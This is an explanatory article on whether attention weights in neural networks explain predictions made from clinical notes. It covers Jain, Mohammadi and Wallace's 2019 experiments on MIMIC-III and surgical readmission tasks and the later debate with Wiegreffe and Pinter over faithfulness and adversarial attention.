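# Byron Wallace on attention as an explanation for predictions from clinical notes

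## Attention weights over a clinical note and what it means to explain a prediction

Many neural networks that process text use attention, which gives each word a weight that sets how much the word counts in the network's output. The weights are easy to display, so researchers have often presented the words with the largest weights as the reason for the output. In medicine, the text may be a patient's chart and the output may be the patient's risk of dying.

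Byron Wallace, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, works on language processing for health. Khoury College, the university's school of computing, also describes him as an expert on neural network interpretability, the study of why networks produce the outputs they do. In *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019) found that attention makes predictions from clinical notes more accurate, but that treating its weights as explanations of those predictions is unwarranted.

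### Why notes are worth using, and hard to use

A patient's electronic health record (EHR) holds laboratory values, drug orders and billing codes in structured fields, which a statistical model can use almost directly. The rest is free text written by doctors and nurses. *ClinicalBert* (Huang, Altosaar and Ranganath, 2019) lists some of what the text adds: symptoms, the reasons for a diagnosis, daily activities and the patient's history. A model with access to the notes might therefore identify a patient at risk of returning to hospital within 30 days, or of dying within a year, whom a model using only the structured fields would miss.

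Most of the notes in this line of research come from a single hospital. In *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2016) released the records of 38,597 adults who stayed in intensive care at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012, along with those of several thousand newborns. The free text consists of about two million documents, including progress notes, discharge summaries and reports on scans and electrocardiograms. Before the release, the team removed names and addresses and shifted each patient's dates into the years 2100 to 2200. Researchers can obtain the data after taking a course on protecting human subjects and signing a data use agreement. This openness makes results easy to reproduce, but it also means that many findings about clinical notes are based on how one Boston hospital wrote them. The successor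 database, MIMIC-IV, covers about 364,627 people according to *M3* (2026), but they are patients of the same hospital.

The notes are long. In the tasks that Jain and colleagues set, one patient's text averages between 2,586 and 3,901 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks). By comparison, *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), a general study of attention across many kinds of text, used a collection of film reviews that average 179 tokens.

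Much of that length adds no new information about the patient. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, analysed 60,127 progress notes from one American intensive care unit. Notes by residents, who are doctors in training, had a median length of 10,690 characters. Residents had copied 50% of this text from elsewhere in the chart, templates and similar tools had filled in 34%, and the residents had typed or dictated only 16%. Duplication is also common outside that unit. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (2022) covers more than 100 million notes, and duplicates make up over half of their text. Grattan and colleagues also checked 173 notes by hand and found 521 errors in copied passages, including 58 descriptions that no longer fitted the patient's condition.

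A network that predicts an outcome from such a record has to find a few relevant phrases among thousands of irrelevant ones. Jain and colleagues saw this as a reason to try attention, which can give more weight to the relevant words and little to the rest.

### From words to a prediction

The network first turns each word into a vector of 300 numbers, whose starting values come from earlier training on biomedical text. Jain and colleagues replaced every word containing a digit with the same placeholder, so the network receives a laboratory value only as a marker that a number was there.

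An encoder then processes the word vectors. The study's main encoder is a BiLSTM, which runs through the text in both directions and produces a hidden vector h_t for each position t. This vector reflects both the word at position t and its context, so the vector for "failure" can differ depending on whether "respiratory" or "no history of heart" comes before it.

Attention works on these hidden vectors. For each one the network computes a score:

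s_t = v · tanh(W h_t + b)

Training sets the matrix W and the vectors v and b, which are the same for every word. W and b transform the hidden vector, tanh squeezes each entry of the result into the range between −1 and 1, and the product with v reduces the entries to one number. Researchers call this additive attention. A function called softmax then converts the scores for all T words into weights:

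α_t = exp(s_t) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_T))

The weights are positive and sum to one. In a three-word note with scores of 2, 0 and 0, the first word receives a weight of about 0.79 and the others about 0.11 each. In a note of 3,900 words, an even split would give each word about 0.00026, so a word with a weight of 0.05 has nearly 200 times its even share.

The network next adds up the hidden vectors in proportion to their weights, and computes its output from the sum:

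h_α = α_1 h_1 + … + α_T h_T

ŷ = σ(θ · h_α)

Here θ is another vector learned in training, and for a yes-or-no outcome σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The network trains on notes and outcomes, without labels for which words should matter, so training adjusts the attention weights only to improve the prediction.

The formulas give some reason for caution. The quantity θ · h_α is a sum of terms α_t (θ · h_t), so each position contributes its weight multiplied by θ · h_t, which may be positive, negative or close to zero. A position with a large weight can therefore raise the predicted risk, lower it or hardly affect it, and the weight alone does not show which. Because h_t also encodes context, the weight on position t applies to information from other words as well as from the word at that position.

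A heatmap shades each word of the text more strongly where its weight α_t is larger, and leaves out the second factor. Jain and Wallace show one for a film review that their network scored 0.01, meaning almost certainly negative. The word "waste" stands out, and they remark that it is tempting to hold it largely responsible. The clinical paper contains similar pictures of MIMIC-III notes, with colours that compare two sets of weights. Filler Latin replaces all but the most relevant words to protect the patients. In one note the legible words include "respiratory failure", "tracheostomy" and "effusions", the sort of words a doctor would expect to lead to a worrying prediction.

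### Faithful, plausible and useful explanations

Whether such a picture explains anything depends on what one wants from an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that researchers often conflate different standards. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what made the model produce its output, and plausible if a human reader finds it convincing. Usefulness is separate from both. A useful explanation helps its reader do a task better, which for a clinician means making a better decision.

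The words that a heatmap highlights can be very different from the features that the prediction depends on. Suppose doctors at a hospital use a special note template for patients whose treatment is failing, and many of these patients die. A network trained on the hospital's notes learns to predict death from the template's headings. Its encoder adds information about the headings to the hidden vectors of nearby words, including "respiratory failure", which appears under one of them. The network gives that phrase a high attention weight, so the heatmap highlights it even though the prediction depends on the headings.

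A physician will find this explanation plausible, since respiratory failure does kill people, but it is unfaithful. Deleting "respiratory failure" while keeping the template would not change the predicted risk, and moving the words into an ordinary note would not raise that note's predicted risk.

The heatmap may help a doctor who had overlooked the highlighted phrase in a very long record, because it draws attention to a real problem even though the phrase had no effect on the score. But it misleads a doctor who uses it to decide whether to believe the score, because it suggests a medical reason for a prediction that depends on the note's template. If the hospital redesigned the template, the predictions would go wrong, and the heatmap might look as sensible as before. A heatmap that highlighted the template's headings would be faithful. Most clinicians would find it absurd, but it would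 show engineers what they needed to know before allowing the model to be used on a ward.

Jacovi and Goldberg give a more extreme example, a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users perform better because they put more trust in answers with sensible-looking highlights, but they learn nothing from the highlights about how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither users' performance nor their opinion of an explanation can measure its faithfulness. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the stakes are high, such as when a judge relies on a prediction of reoffending.

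Measuring faithfulness is also difficult because nobody can look up a network's "reasoning" and compare it with the explanation. Researchers use indirect tests, such as deleting the highlighted words to see whether the prediction changes. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, these tests rest on different assumptions, their results can vary between tasks and models, and how to validate faithfulness remains an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will ever be strictly faithful and would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

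Testing whether explanations are plausible and useful requires studies with people. *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025) reports one that used biomedical literature rather than patients' notes. The network classified the documents accurately, but participants did not find its attention weights particularly helpful as explanations, and their view varied significantly with how the weights were displayed. The study measured only how helpful the weights seemed, not whether a heatmap over a chart improves a clinician's decisions.

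### Attention as an explanation in practice

Huang and colleagues posted ClinicalBERT, a version of the language model BERT with additional training on MIMIC-III notes, in April 2019, the same month Jain and colleagues posted their clinical paper. It predicted readmission within 30 days better than a BiLSTM did. Its attention is more elaborate than the kind described above. Each of its 144 attention mechanisms computes, for every word, a set of weights over all the words in the passage, so one sentence yields 144 grids of weights.

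Huang and colleagues wrote that these weights "can be used as an interpretability tool for clinicians". Their evidence was a set of heatmaps, mostly for one typical sentence about a patient with heart failure and sepsis. In one heatmap, "acute" and "chronic" receive high weights in every word's row, which Huang and colleagues took as a sign that "chronic" predicts readmission. Other heatmaps show the weight on neighbouring words, and the researchers called one less interpretable. The heatmaps show where the weights fall, but establishing that "chronic" raised the risk score would require changing the word, or its weights, and observing the output.

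Wallace had made a similar claim. Zhang, Marshall and Wallace (2016), in *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, built a network that assessed the reliability of clinical trials from the published articles and classified film reviews. People had marked the sentences, called rationales, that supported each label. The network learned from these marks to estimate how likely each sentence was to be a rationale, and used the estimates as weights when it summed the sentence vectors. Zhang and colleagues described this as a supervised form of attention. It was more accurate than a version that learned its weights from the labels alone. They also stated that the top-scoring sentences were "by construction" the ones that most influenced the result.

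That claim was better supported than a similar claim about a heatmap over a BiLSTM would be, because the 2016 network encoded each sentence separately, so a sentence's vector contained no information from neighbouring sentences. But the sentence's effect still depended on the second factor, which the weights leave out. Training on human marks also makes weights look right to humans whether or not they are faithful. Three years later, in a footnote to *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace acknowledged that one of them had presented supervised attention as providing interpretability, and said they did not mean to single out any particular work.

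Clinical papers still present attention this way. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) lists phrases from MIMIC-III nursing notes with their weights in a section on "text attention interpretability". The highest is "worsening hemodynamic instability" at 0.231. *A deep learning fusion network trained with medical records and laryngoscopic images* (2025) shades words such as "hoarseness" in the records of patients with suspected throat cancer, and presents this as making the model more credible and fostering clinicians' trust. The words highlighted in both papers are plausible, but the invented template model would also produce a list of plausible words. Some medical authors are more guarded. *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology*, a 2026 review,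 notes that the reliability of attention weights as explanations is disputed.

Jain and colleagues justified a separate clinical study by arguing that interpretability matters especially in medicine, and that misleading rationales for a prediction "may be particularly harmful in this domain". *Attention is not Explanation* had included two tasks on MIMIC-III discharge summaries, but in these a network only had to recognise diabetes or tell acute from chronic anaemia in a finished summary. The clinical study added forecasts of readmission, death and surgical complications, which a hospital might act on in time to help the patient.

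## The 2019 experiments on hospital notes

### The patients and the five tasks

Jain and colleagues used notes from two Boston hospitals. Three of their tasks draw on MIMIC-III. For readmission, the network predicts whether a patient will return within 30 days, using all notes from admission until the patient leaves intensive care. For mortality, it predicts whether the patient will die within a year, using all notes up to discharge except the discharge summary. For phenotyping, it predicts which of 25 conditions, such as septicaemia, heart failure and shock, the hospital will record at discharge, using the notes up to the end of the intensive-care stay. Doctors will often have named these conditions in the notes already, so phenotyping is more like recognising a diagnosis than forecasting one.

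The readmission label also covers deaths. Jain and colleagues followed an earlier study in choosing their patients. *Leveraging Temporal Trends for Training Contextual Word Embeddings to Address Bias* uses that study's definition, which counts patients who left intensive care and then either returned to it or died within 30 days. In *Explainable Prediction of Adverse Outcomes Using Clinical Notes*, Lovelace, Hurley and colleagues (2019) object that death and readmission are distinct outcomes and that merging them makes no clinical sense. Merging them also makes heatmaps harder to interpret, because a word highlighted for a high "readmission" risk may be a sign that the patient is dying.

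The other records come from 7,174 patients who had a hip or knee replacement at Massachusetts General Hospital. The network predicts whether a patient will be readmitted within 30 days because of a surgical complication. Jain and colleagues ran hip and knee patients separately, which is why they count four tasks in their abstract and five in their text. In a later study of these patients, *Predicting Unplanned Readmissions Following a Hip or Knee Arthroplasty* (2020), Mohammadi, Jain and colleagues labelled a patient as a positive case if the hospital readmitted them within 30 days with a diagnosis code from a hand-picked list of complications. They warn that the list may be incomplete.

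The two hospitals' test sets differ greatly in size. Each MIMIC-III task has 5,000 test cases, with 735 positives for readmission and 677 for mortality. The hip test set has 794 cases with 75 complications, and the knee test set has 630 with 48.

### Does attention make the predictions more accurate?

The main measure of accuracy is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It equals the probability that the model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than for a randomly chosen one who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

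When an outcome is rare, a model can have a high AUC and still raise many false alarms, so Jain and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve (PR AUC). Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, and recall is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. Guessing gives a PR AUC roughly equal to the share of patients with the outcome, about 0.08 for knee surgery.

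They compared the BiLSTM, with and without attention, to logistic regression on word counts. This much older method learns one coefficient for each word, adds up the coefficients of the words in the note, and ignores their order. Each cell below gives the AUC and then the PR AUC.

| Task | Logistic regression | BiLSTM without attention | BiLSTM with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.70 / 0.29 | 0.63 / 0.22 | 0.71 / 0.30 |
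| Mortality | 0.82 / 0.46 | 0.74 / 0.29 | 0.83 / 0.47 |
| Knee complications | 0.80 / 0.39 | 0.66 / 0.18 | 0.79 / 0.35 |
| Hip complications | 0.76 / 0.32 | 0.63 / 0.16 | 0.75 / 0.24 |
| Phenotyping | 0.86 / 0.59 | 0.78 / 0.41 | 0.86 / 0.58 |

Attention raises the BiLSTM's AUC by 0.08 to 0.13, which only brings it level with logistic regression. The two models' AUCs are within 0.01 of each other on every task, and logistic regression has a clearly better PR AUC for hip complications. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, calling the networks with attention competitive but "not decisively better".

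The table has no error bars, which would matter most for the surgical figures. By a standard approximation, an AUC of 0.79 measured on 48 complications and 582 other cases has a 95% margin of about plus or minus 0.08. For readmission, the margin is about 0.02. Comparisons between models on the same patients are somewhat more precise, but differences of 0.01 still mean little. The gain from adding attention to the BiLSTM is large enough to hold up despite this uncertainty.

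It is less certain how far that gain extends to other networks. Jain and colleagues do not say how the BiLSTM without attention combines thousands of hidden vectors into one, and a poor method would make attention look better. Lovelace and colleagues used a convolutional network, which processes short runs of neighbouring words, and kept the highest value of each feature across the notes. When they replaced that last step with attention, the AUC changed by between −0.01 and +0.05 across their readmission and mortality tasks. In the abstract of the 2019 paper, Jain and colleagues call attention "critical" for neural encoders of notes, but this evidence supports that claim only for the BiLSTM.

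Mohammadi and colleagues later found that predicting complications in the surgical patients did not require a BiLSTM. They used validation data to choose between models, and the best ones ignored word order and averaged the word vectors, with attention for hip surgery and without it for knee surgery. On the test data, the hip model had an AUC of 0.846 and the knee model had one of 0.822. The knee model had scored 0.946 on the validation data, and such a large drop shows how unreliable these figures are when few patients have complications.

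Word counts have remained hard to beat. *HERMES* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) predicted death in hospital and readmission from the first 48 hours of MIMIC-III notes. Logistic regression on weighted word counts reached AUCs of 0.84 for death and 0.77 for readmission. ClinicalBERT reached 0.71 and 0.68, and the language model GPT-5.4 mini, without training on the task, 0.72 and 0.50. The researchers' own system, which uses a language model to turn the notes into a graph of findings and treatments, did slightly better than word counts, at 0.86 and 0.78.

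Evidence on language models more broadly is mixed. Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025) found them worse than models trained on a hospital's own data in *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*. The benchmark study *ClinicRealm* challenges that view. Palacios, Qi and colleagues (2026) also tested their language-model system on MIMIC-IV in *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records*. It beat every trained model at predicting death within a year, but did worse than trained models at predicting readmission and death in hospital.

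### Agreement with gradient importance

Jain and colleagues next compared the attention weights with gradient importance, which measures how much the output changes when a word's input changes slightly. If a heatmap shows which words matter, the two measures should rank the words of a note similarly. The procedure comes from Jain and Wallace, who held the attention weights fixed while computing the gradients, so the gradients leave out any effect a word has by changing those weights.

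Kendall's τ measures the agreement. It takes every pair of words in the note and checks whether both measures put the same word of the pair first:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation and −1 means reversed rankings. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.37 means that the two measures agree on the order of about 68% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

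Jain and colleagues ran the test on the BiLSTM and on a simpler projection encoder, which transforms each word's vector separately and so adds no context. They averaged τ over the notes in each class.

| Task | BiLSTM, negative / positive cases | Projection encoder, negative / positive cases |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.37 / 0.38 | 0.65 / 0.64 |
| Mortality | 0.33 / 0.35 | 0.76 / 0.76 |
| Knee complications | 0.38 / 0.49 | 0.65 / 0.60 |
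| Hip complications | 0.24 / 0.33 | 0.59 / 0.55 |
| Phenotyping (all cases) | 0.24 | 0.89 |

For the BiLSTM, all these correlations are weak or moderate, yet the share of notes with a statistically significant correlation rounds to 100% on every task because the notes are long. If two rankings of n words are unrelated, τ varies around zero with a standard deviation of about √(4/(9n)) when n is large. For 2,600 words that is 0.013, so any τ above roughly 0.026 counts as significant, and 0.24 is 18 standard deviations from zero. In a 19-word sentence, τ must exceed about 0.33 to be significant. Jain and Wallace found average correlations of about 0.35 in film-review sentences of that length, and only about half of the sentences reached significance. Significance in a long note therefore shows that the two rankings are related, but not that they agree closely enough for one to substitute for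 the other.

Irrelevant words may explain the low values of τ. They make up most of a clinical note, and τ weights the order of two irrelevant words as heavily as the order of "tracheostomy" and "the". Attention and gradients could agree on the ten words that a heatmap highlights and still have a low τ because they order thousands of filler words differently. Jain and Wallace concede that agreement may be strong among the top words alone, but they reply that filler words should also lower τ for the projection encoder, where it is high.

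The mathematics weakens that reply. With attention fixed, the gradient importance g_t of the word at position t is proportional to

α_t |θ · ∂h_t/∂x_t| for the projection encoder, and

|α_1 θ · ∂h_1/∂x_t + … + α_T θ · ∂h_T/∂x_t| for the BiLSTM,

where x_t is the word's input. In the first expression the attention weight α_t is itself a factor of the importance score, so the two rankings will tend to agree even on filler words. In the second, the word affects the hidden vectors at other positions too, and their weights also count. The contrast between the encoders is therefore good evidence that the BiLSTM spreads a word's influence over the text, as Jain and Wallace suspected, but poor evidence about how much noise the filler words add.

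Another of their results is better evidence against the objection. They also measured importance by deleting words one at a time, and for the BiLSTM this ranking agreed with the gradient ranking considerably more than attention agreed with either. Two independent measures would not agree so well if the order of most words were pure noise. The clinical paper does not repeat the deletion test on its five tasks. Gradients are not a definitive account of how a network works either, and Jain and colleagues note that interpreting them has its own problems.

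### Counterfactual attention

In the second test, the researchers replace the attention weights and check whether the prediction changes. They run the network on the note as usual, keep its hidden vectors and all its other parameters fixed, and recompute the output with the new attention weights.

They measure the change in the output by total variation distance (TVD), half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new probabilities of each possible outcome:

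TVD(ŷ, ỹ) = ½ Σ_i |ŷ_i − ỹ_i|

For a yes-or-no outcome, the TVD is the change in the predicted risk. If the risk moves from 0.694 to 0.699, the TVD is 0.005.

To measure how far the weights themselves have moved, they use the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). It compares each set of weights with m, the average of the two:

JSD(α, α̃) = ½ KL(α ‖ m) + ½ KL(α̃ ‖ m), where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_t p_t ln(p_t / q_t)

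Identical weights have a JSD of 0. The maximum is ln 2, or about 0.69, which occurs when no word has weight in both sets.

An invented three-word note shows how attention weights can change a lot while the output barely changes. The output depends on the weighted average of the words' scores θ · h_t, which differ from the scores that determine attention. Suppose the words' scores are 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9, and the attention weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The weighted average is 2.00 and the predicted risk is 0.881. Swapping the first and last weights changes the average to 1.93 and the risk to 0.873. The JSD between the two sets of weights is 0.31, a substantial shift, and a heatmap would highlight the third word instead of the first, but the TVD between the two predictions is below 0.01.

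If the scores are instead 4, −1 and −1, the original weights give an average of 3.0 and a risk of 0.953. The same shift in weights lowers the average to −0.5 and the risk to 0.378, so here the prediction does depend on where the weight falls. The test therefore shows whether the hidden vectors at different positions push the output in the same direction by similar amounts. A BiLSTM can easily produce vectors that do this, because it can copy the evidence from one phrase into the vectors of many other words.

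Jain and colleagues chose the replacement weights in two ways. First, they randomly shuffled the original weights among the words 100 times for each note and took the median TVD. They plotted this median against the note's largest weight, since shuffling nearly equal weights would have little effect in any network. The informative cases are notes in which one word has most of the weight and shuffling still leaves the prediction unchanged.

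The second way was to search for adversarial attention, the most different weights that leave the prediction almost unchanged. For a single alternative α̃, the problem is:

maximise JSD(α̃, α) subject to TVD(ŷ(α̃), ŷ(α)) ≤ ε

Jain and Wallace, whose method this is, set ε to 0.01 for text classification. Their full version looks for k alternatives at once, α^(1) to α^(k), and also rewards them for differing from one another:

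maximise Σ_i JSD(α^(i), α) + (1 / k(k−1)) Σ_{i<j} JSD(α^(i), α^(j))

The same limit on TVD applies to each alternative. An optimiser adjusts the weights step by step, with a heavy penalty for exceeding the limit. The result for each note is the largest JSD among the alternatives that stayed within the limit.

Jain and colleagues report that predictions stayed the same under alternative attention weights "in a significant majority of cases". They report this for the BiLSTM, the projection encoder and a convolutional network, in plots without percentages. In the note containing "respiratory failure" and "tracheostomy", the adversarial weights changed the output from 0.694 to 0.699. They conclude that one cannot say the model made a prediction because it attended to certain words, but critics soon disputed this conclusion.

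Some of these predictions may seem unchanged only because TVD is the measure. If the weighted average rises from −6 to −5, the odds of the outcome increase 2.7 times, but the predicted risk rises only from 0.0025 to 0.0067, which counts as a negligible change. At least 85% of the test cases in each yes-or-no task are negative, so many predictions are probably low enough for this to matter. The problem doesn't affect the tracheostomy note, which has a predicted risk near 0.7.

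### Log-odds attention

The third test was new in the clinical paper. Logistic regression gives each word w a coefficient β_w with a clear meaning, the amount by which the word raises or lowers the log odds of the outcome. Jain and colleagues put these coefficients into the softmax in place of the learned scores s_t, so the word at position t gets a weight proportional to exp(β_{w_t}).

They wrote that they used the absolute value of the coefficients, but their formula omits it. Suppose three words have coefficients of 2, −2 and 0. With absolute values, the weights are 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, so a word that lowers the risk gets as much attention as one that raises it. Without them, the weights are 0.87, 0.02 and 0.12, so the word that lowers the risk gets almost none.

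They used these weights in two ways. First, they took a network that had learned its own attention and swapped in the log-odds weights at test time, to test whether a trained network still works when its attention changes. Second, they fixed the log-odds weights from the start and trained the rest of the network around them, to test whether a different network with different attention can be equally accurate. The cells again give the AUC and then the PR AUC.

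| Task | Learned attention | Log odds at test time | Log odds in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.71 / 0.30 | 0.69 / 0.26 | 0.71 / 0.29 |
| Mortality | 0.83 / 0.47 | 0.80 / 0.41 | 0.82 / 0.42 |
| Knee complications | 0.79 / 0.35 | 0.81 / 0.34 | 0.81 / 0.38 |
| Hip complications | 0.75 / 0.24 | 0.74 / 0.26 | 0.78 / 0.29 |
| Phenotyping | 0.86 / 0.58 | 0.81 / 0.48 | 0.85 / 0.56 |

Jain and colleagues write that the swap at test time does not significantly degrade performance on most datasets, and even improves it for knee surgery. Their figures only partly support this. The knee improvement is 0.02 in AUC on 48 complications, and the PR AUC falls slightly. On all three MIMIC-III tasks, where the test sets are large, both measures fall. Phenotyping falls most, from 0.86 to 0.81 in AUC and from 0.58 to 0.48 in PR AUC. Attention had raised the BiLSTM's phenotyping AUC by 0.08, so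 the swap undoes more than half of that gain, compared with about a third for mortality and a quarter for readmission. A trained network does depend on its learned attention weights to some degree, even if many individual predictions stay the same when those weights change.

Training with log-odds weights reduces performance much less. The AUC stays within 0.01 of learned attention on the MIMIC-III tasks and is higher on both surgical tasks, although the PR AUC for mortality falls from 0.47 to 0.42. The log-odds weights can differ considerably from the learned ones, so two networks may reach similar accuracy while their heatmaps highlight different words. But the networks' parameters are trained separately, so each heatmap could in principle correctly explain its own network's predictions. The swap at test time more directly tests whether a network's heatmap explains its predictions, and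 its results are less favourable to the paper's argument.

### The conclusion Jain and colleagues drew

Jain and colleagues conclude the paper by saying that treating the weights as explanations "is unwarranted". This is stronger than their introduction, where they call the results mixed and advise against treating attention weights as meaningful explanations "in general". The milder wording fits the data better, because the weights do correlate with gradient importance and replacing them harms phenotyping.

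No clinician judged any of the heatmaps. Lovelace and colleagues criticised the paper for this, arguing that judging the quality of an explanation requires human analysis, and examined the heatmaps of their own convolutional network. The network highlighted liver and heart disease and phrases such as "multiple admissions" for patients at high risk of readmission, and end-of-life care and metastatic cancer for patients at high risk of death. They concluded that attention meaningfully explained the predictions. However, sensible words show only that an explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful, which is what Jain and colleagues had been testing.

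Neither team studied whether heatmaps help doctors make decisions. Even the value of the predictions was uncertain for the surgical patients. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that they never compared their models' risk scores with the surgeons' own assessments, which might have been hard to beat.

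## Whether a different heatmap with the same prediction refutes an explanation

The case against heatmaps over hospital notes comes from *Attention is not Explanation*, where Jain and Wallace argued from three premises. The first is that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters. The second is that very different weights should lead to a different prediction. The third is that an explanation must be faithful, meaning that it identifies the words responsible for the output and not just words that look sensible. Jain and Wallace ran experiments on agreement and on replacing the weights, but assumed the third premise. Critics soon disputed parts of the argument, using the paper's own clinical tasks on diabetes and anaemia.

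### Agreement with other measures of importance

On these two tasks, the BiLSTM's attention agrees with gradient importance about as well as it did in the best of the later forecasting tasks. Kendall's τ averages 0.40 to 0.47, compared with 0.75 to 0.77 for the projection encoder. Measuring importance by deleting words one at a time gives nearly the same figures for the BiLSTM. Jain and Wallace argue that attention agrees poorly with several measures at once. They do not present gradients or deletions as the truth about a network, and they call how high the correlation should be "an admittedly subjective question."

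Wiegreffe and Pinter made the main rebuttal in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They found the correlations convincing but criticized the replacement of weights. Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith added independent evidence in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019). They erased hidden vectors instead of words in the text, so they could compare each weight directly with the vector it multiplies. The weights were still "only noisy predictors" of which vectors mattered.

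Lovelace and colleagues accepted that the correlations raise a problem for BiLSTMs, so they used a convolutional encoder instead. They reasoned that it is closely related to the projection encoder, whose attention agrees much better with gradients. They also cited Serrano and Smith, who had found convolutional models easier to interpret than recurrent ones such as the BiLSTM.

The projection result only partly supports this choice. The filters that Lovelace and colleagues used span one, two or three words, so a highlighted phrase is the text that went into the hidden vector. This is not guaranteed with a BiLSTM. But much of the projection encoder's high τ follows from the formula, because the attention weight is a factor of the gradient. Neither Lovelace and colleagues nor Jain and colleagues report a correlation for a convolutional network on clinical notes. In Jain and colleagues' replacement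 experiments, most predictions stayed the same for the convolutional and projection encoders too.

A convolutional encoder therefore helps locate the evidence, but a phrase's attention weight alone does not show how the phrase affected the predicted risk. Lovelace and colleagues could have addressed this by multiplying each weight by θ · h_t, but their word clouds scale phrases only by attention weight.

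### Replacing the weights

A trained module computes the attention weights from the hidden vectors, and the module and the encoder adapt to each other during training. Jain and Wallace replaced these computed weights with their own. Wiegreffe and Pinter object that nobody had shown that an actual network would produce those replacements. Jain and Wallace concede in their limitations section that their adversarial weights may be unlikely under the module's parameters.

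Searching separately for each note also made alternatives easy to find. To preserve a yes-or-no prediction, the new weights only need to leave one number unchanged, the weighted average of the scores θ · h_t. The diabetes summaries average 1,858 tokens, so the search can adjust about that many weights to meet this one condition.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also deny that an explanation has to be the only possible one. They write that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation". Lovelace and colleagues agree, arguing that the network was trained to weight the text in a certain way, regardless of what other weights might have produced.

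This reply works only in some cases. Suppose a summary mentions diabetes in the patient's history and insulin in the medication list. If moving the weight from "diabetes" to "insulin" leaves the prediction unchanged, the original heatmap was incomplete but still pointed to real evidence. The reply fails for the film review in which Jain and Wallace's network gave most weight to "waste", while their adversarial weights favoured "was" and produced the same score. "Was" is not evidence of a film's quality, so its vector probably contained information from other words. If so, a large weight does not identify the word that supplied the evidence, which casts doubt on the original heatmap too.

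Replacing the attention weights cannot distinguish these cases, because the hidden vectors stay the same. Running the network on only the highlighted words could distinguish them, because "insulin" alone should still suggest diabetes, while "was" alone should not suggest a bad film. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* that reading the weight on such a mixed vector as the importance of a single word is misleading.

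Jain answered the critics in a blog post, and its main points appear in a later joint talk by Jain and Wiegreffe, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (2023). Jain accepted that one should judge the whole attention model instead of a detached set of weights, but asked why researchers then display heatmaps for a handful of examples. Jain also accepted that a prediction may have several valid causes, and asked whether attention reveals which one the model used. In the original paper, Jain and Wallace had said that when several explanations are plausible, a model should highlight all of them, though they allowed that other people might be satisfied with one sufficient explanation.

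### Tests on diabetes and anaemia

Wiegreffe and Pinter ran their own experiments with the same BiLSTM design. They measured accuracy by the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A model that labelled every case positive would score 0.33 for diabetes and 0.78 for anaemia, where most of the test cases are chronic anaemia, the positive class.

| Network | Attention weights | Diabetes F1 | Anaemia F1 |
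|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | Learned | 0.775 | 0.938 |
| BiLSTM | Equal for every word | 0.706 | 0.899 |
| BiLSTM | Trained to differ from the original | 0.775 | 0.942 |
| Word-by-word network | Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Word-by-word network | Learned by this network | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Word-by-word network | Taken from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Word-by-word network | Taken from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 |

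Wiegreffe and Pinter found that making all the attention weights equal lowered the BiLSTM's F1 by 0.07 for diabetes and 0.04 for anaemia, the largest drops among the six tasks they tried. On two news tasks the drop was below 0.01, so they set those tasks aside, reasoning that attention cannot explain a network that does not need it. The clinical networks pass this check, as the earlier swap to log-odds attention suggested they would. But a network could still need attention for accuracy without its heatmaps explaining individual predictions.

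To find out whether an actual network could produce very different weights, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained one to do so. The adversary (a) learns from all the training notes to copy the original network's predictions (b) while moving its attention away:

loss = TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

A larger λ places more importance on distance from the original attention weights. For diabetes, one adversary matched the original's F1 of 0.775 with weights at an average JSD of 0.409 from the original's. For anaemia, another had an F1 of 0.942 at a JSD of 0.481. In the earlier three-word example, a JSD of 0.31 was enough to move the highlight to a different word.

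Equally accurate networks with very different heatmaps therefore exist for both clinical tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter say this should give pause to anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation" from attention. But they also found that performance falls as the heatmap is pushed further from the original, an effect that Jain and Wallace's note-by-note search had understated. Pushing the diabetes adversary to a JSD of 0.646 reduced its F1 to 0.690.

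The adversary's weights come from a working attention module, but it is a separate network, so both heatmaps could be faithful, as with the networks trained on log-odds attention. Neither this experiment nor Jain and Wallace's can prove on its own that the original heatmap is unfaithful. Together, they show that heatmaps can differ even when the predictions match.

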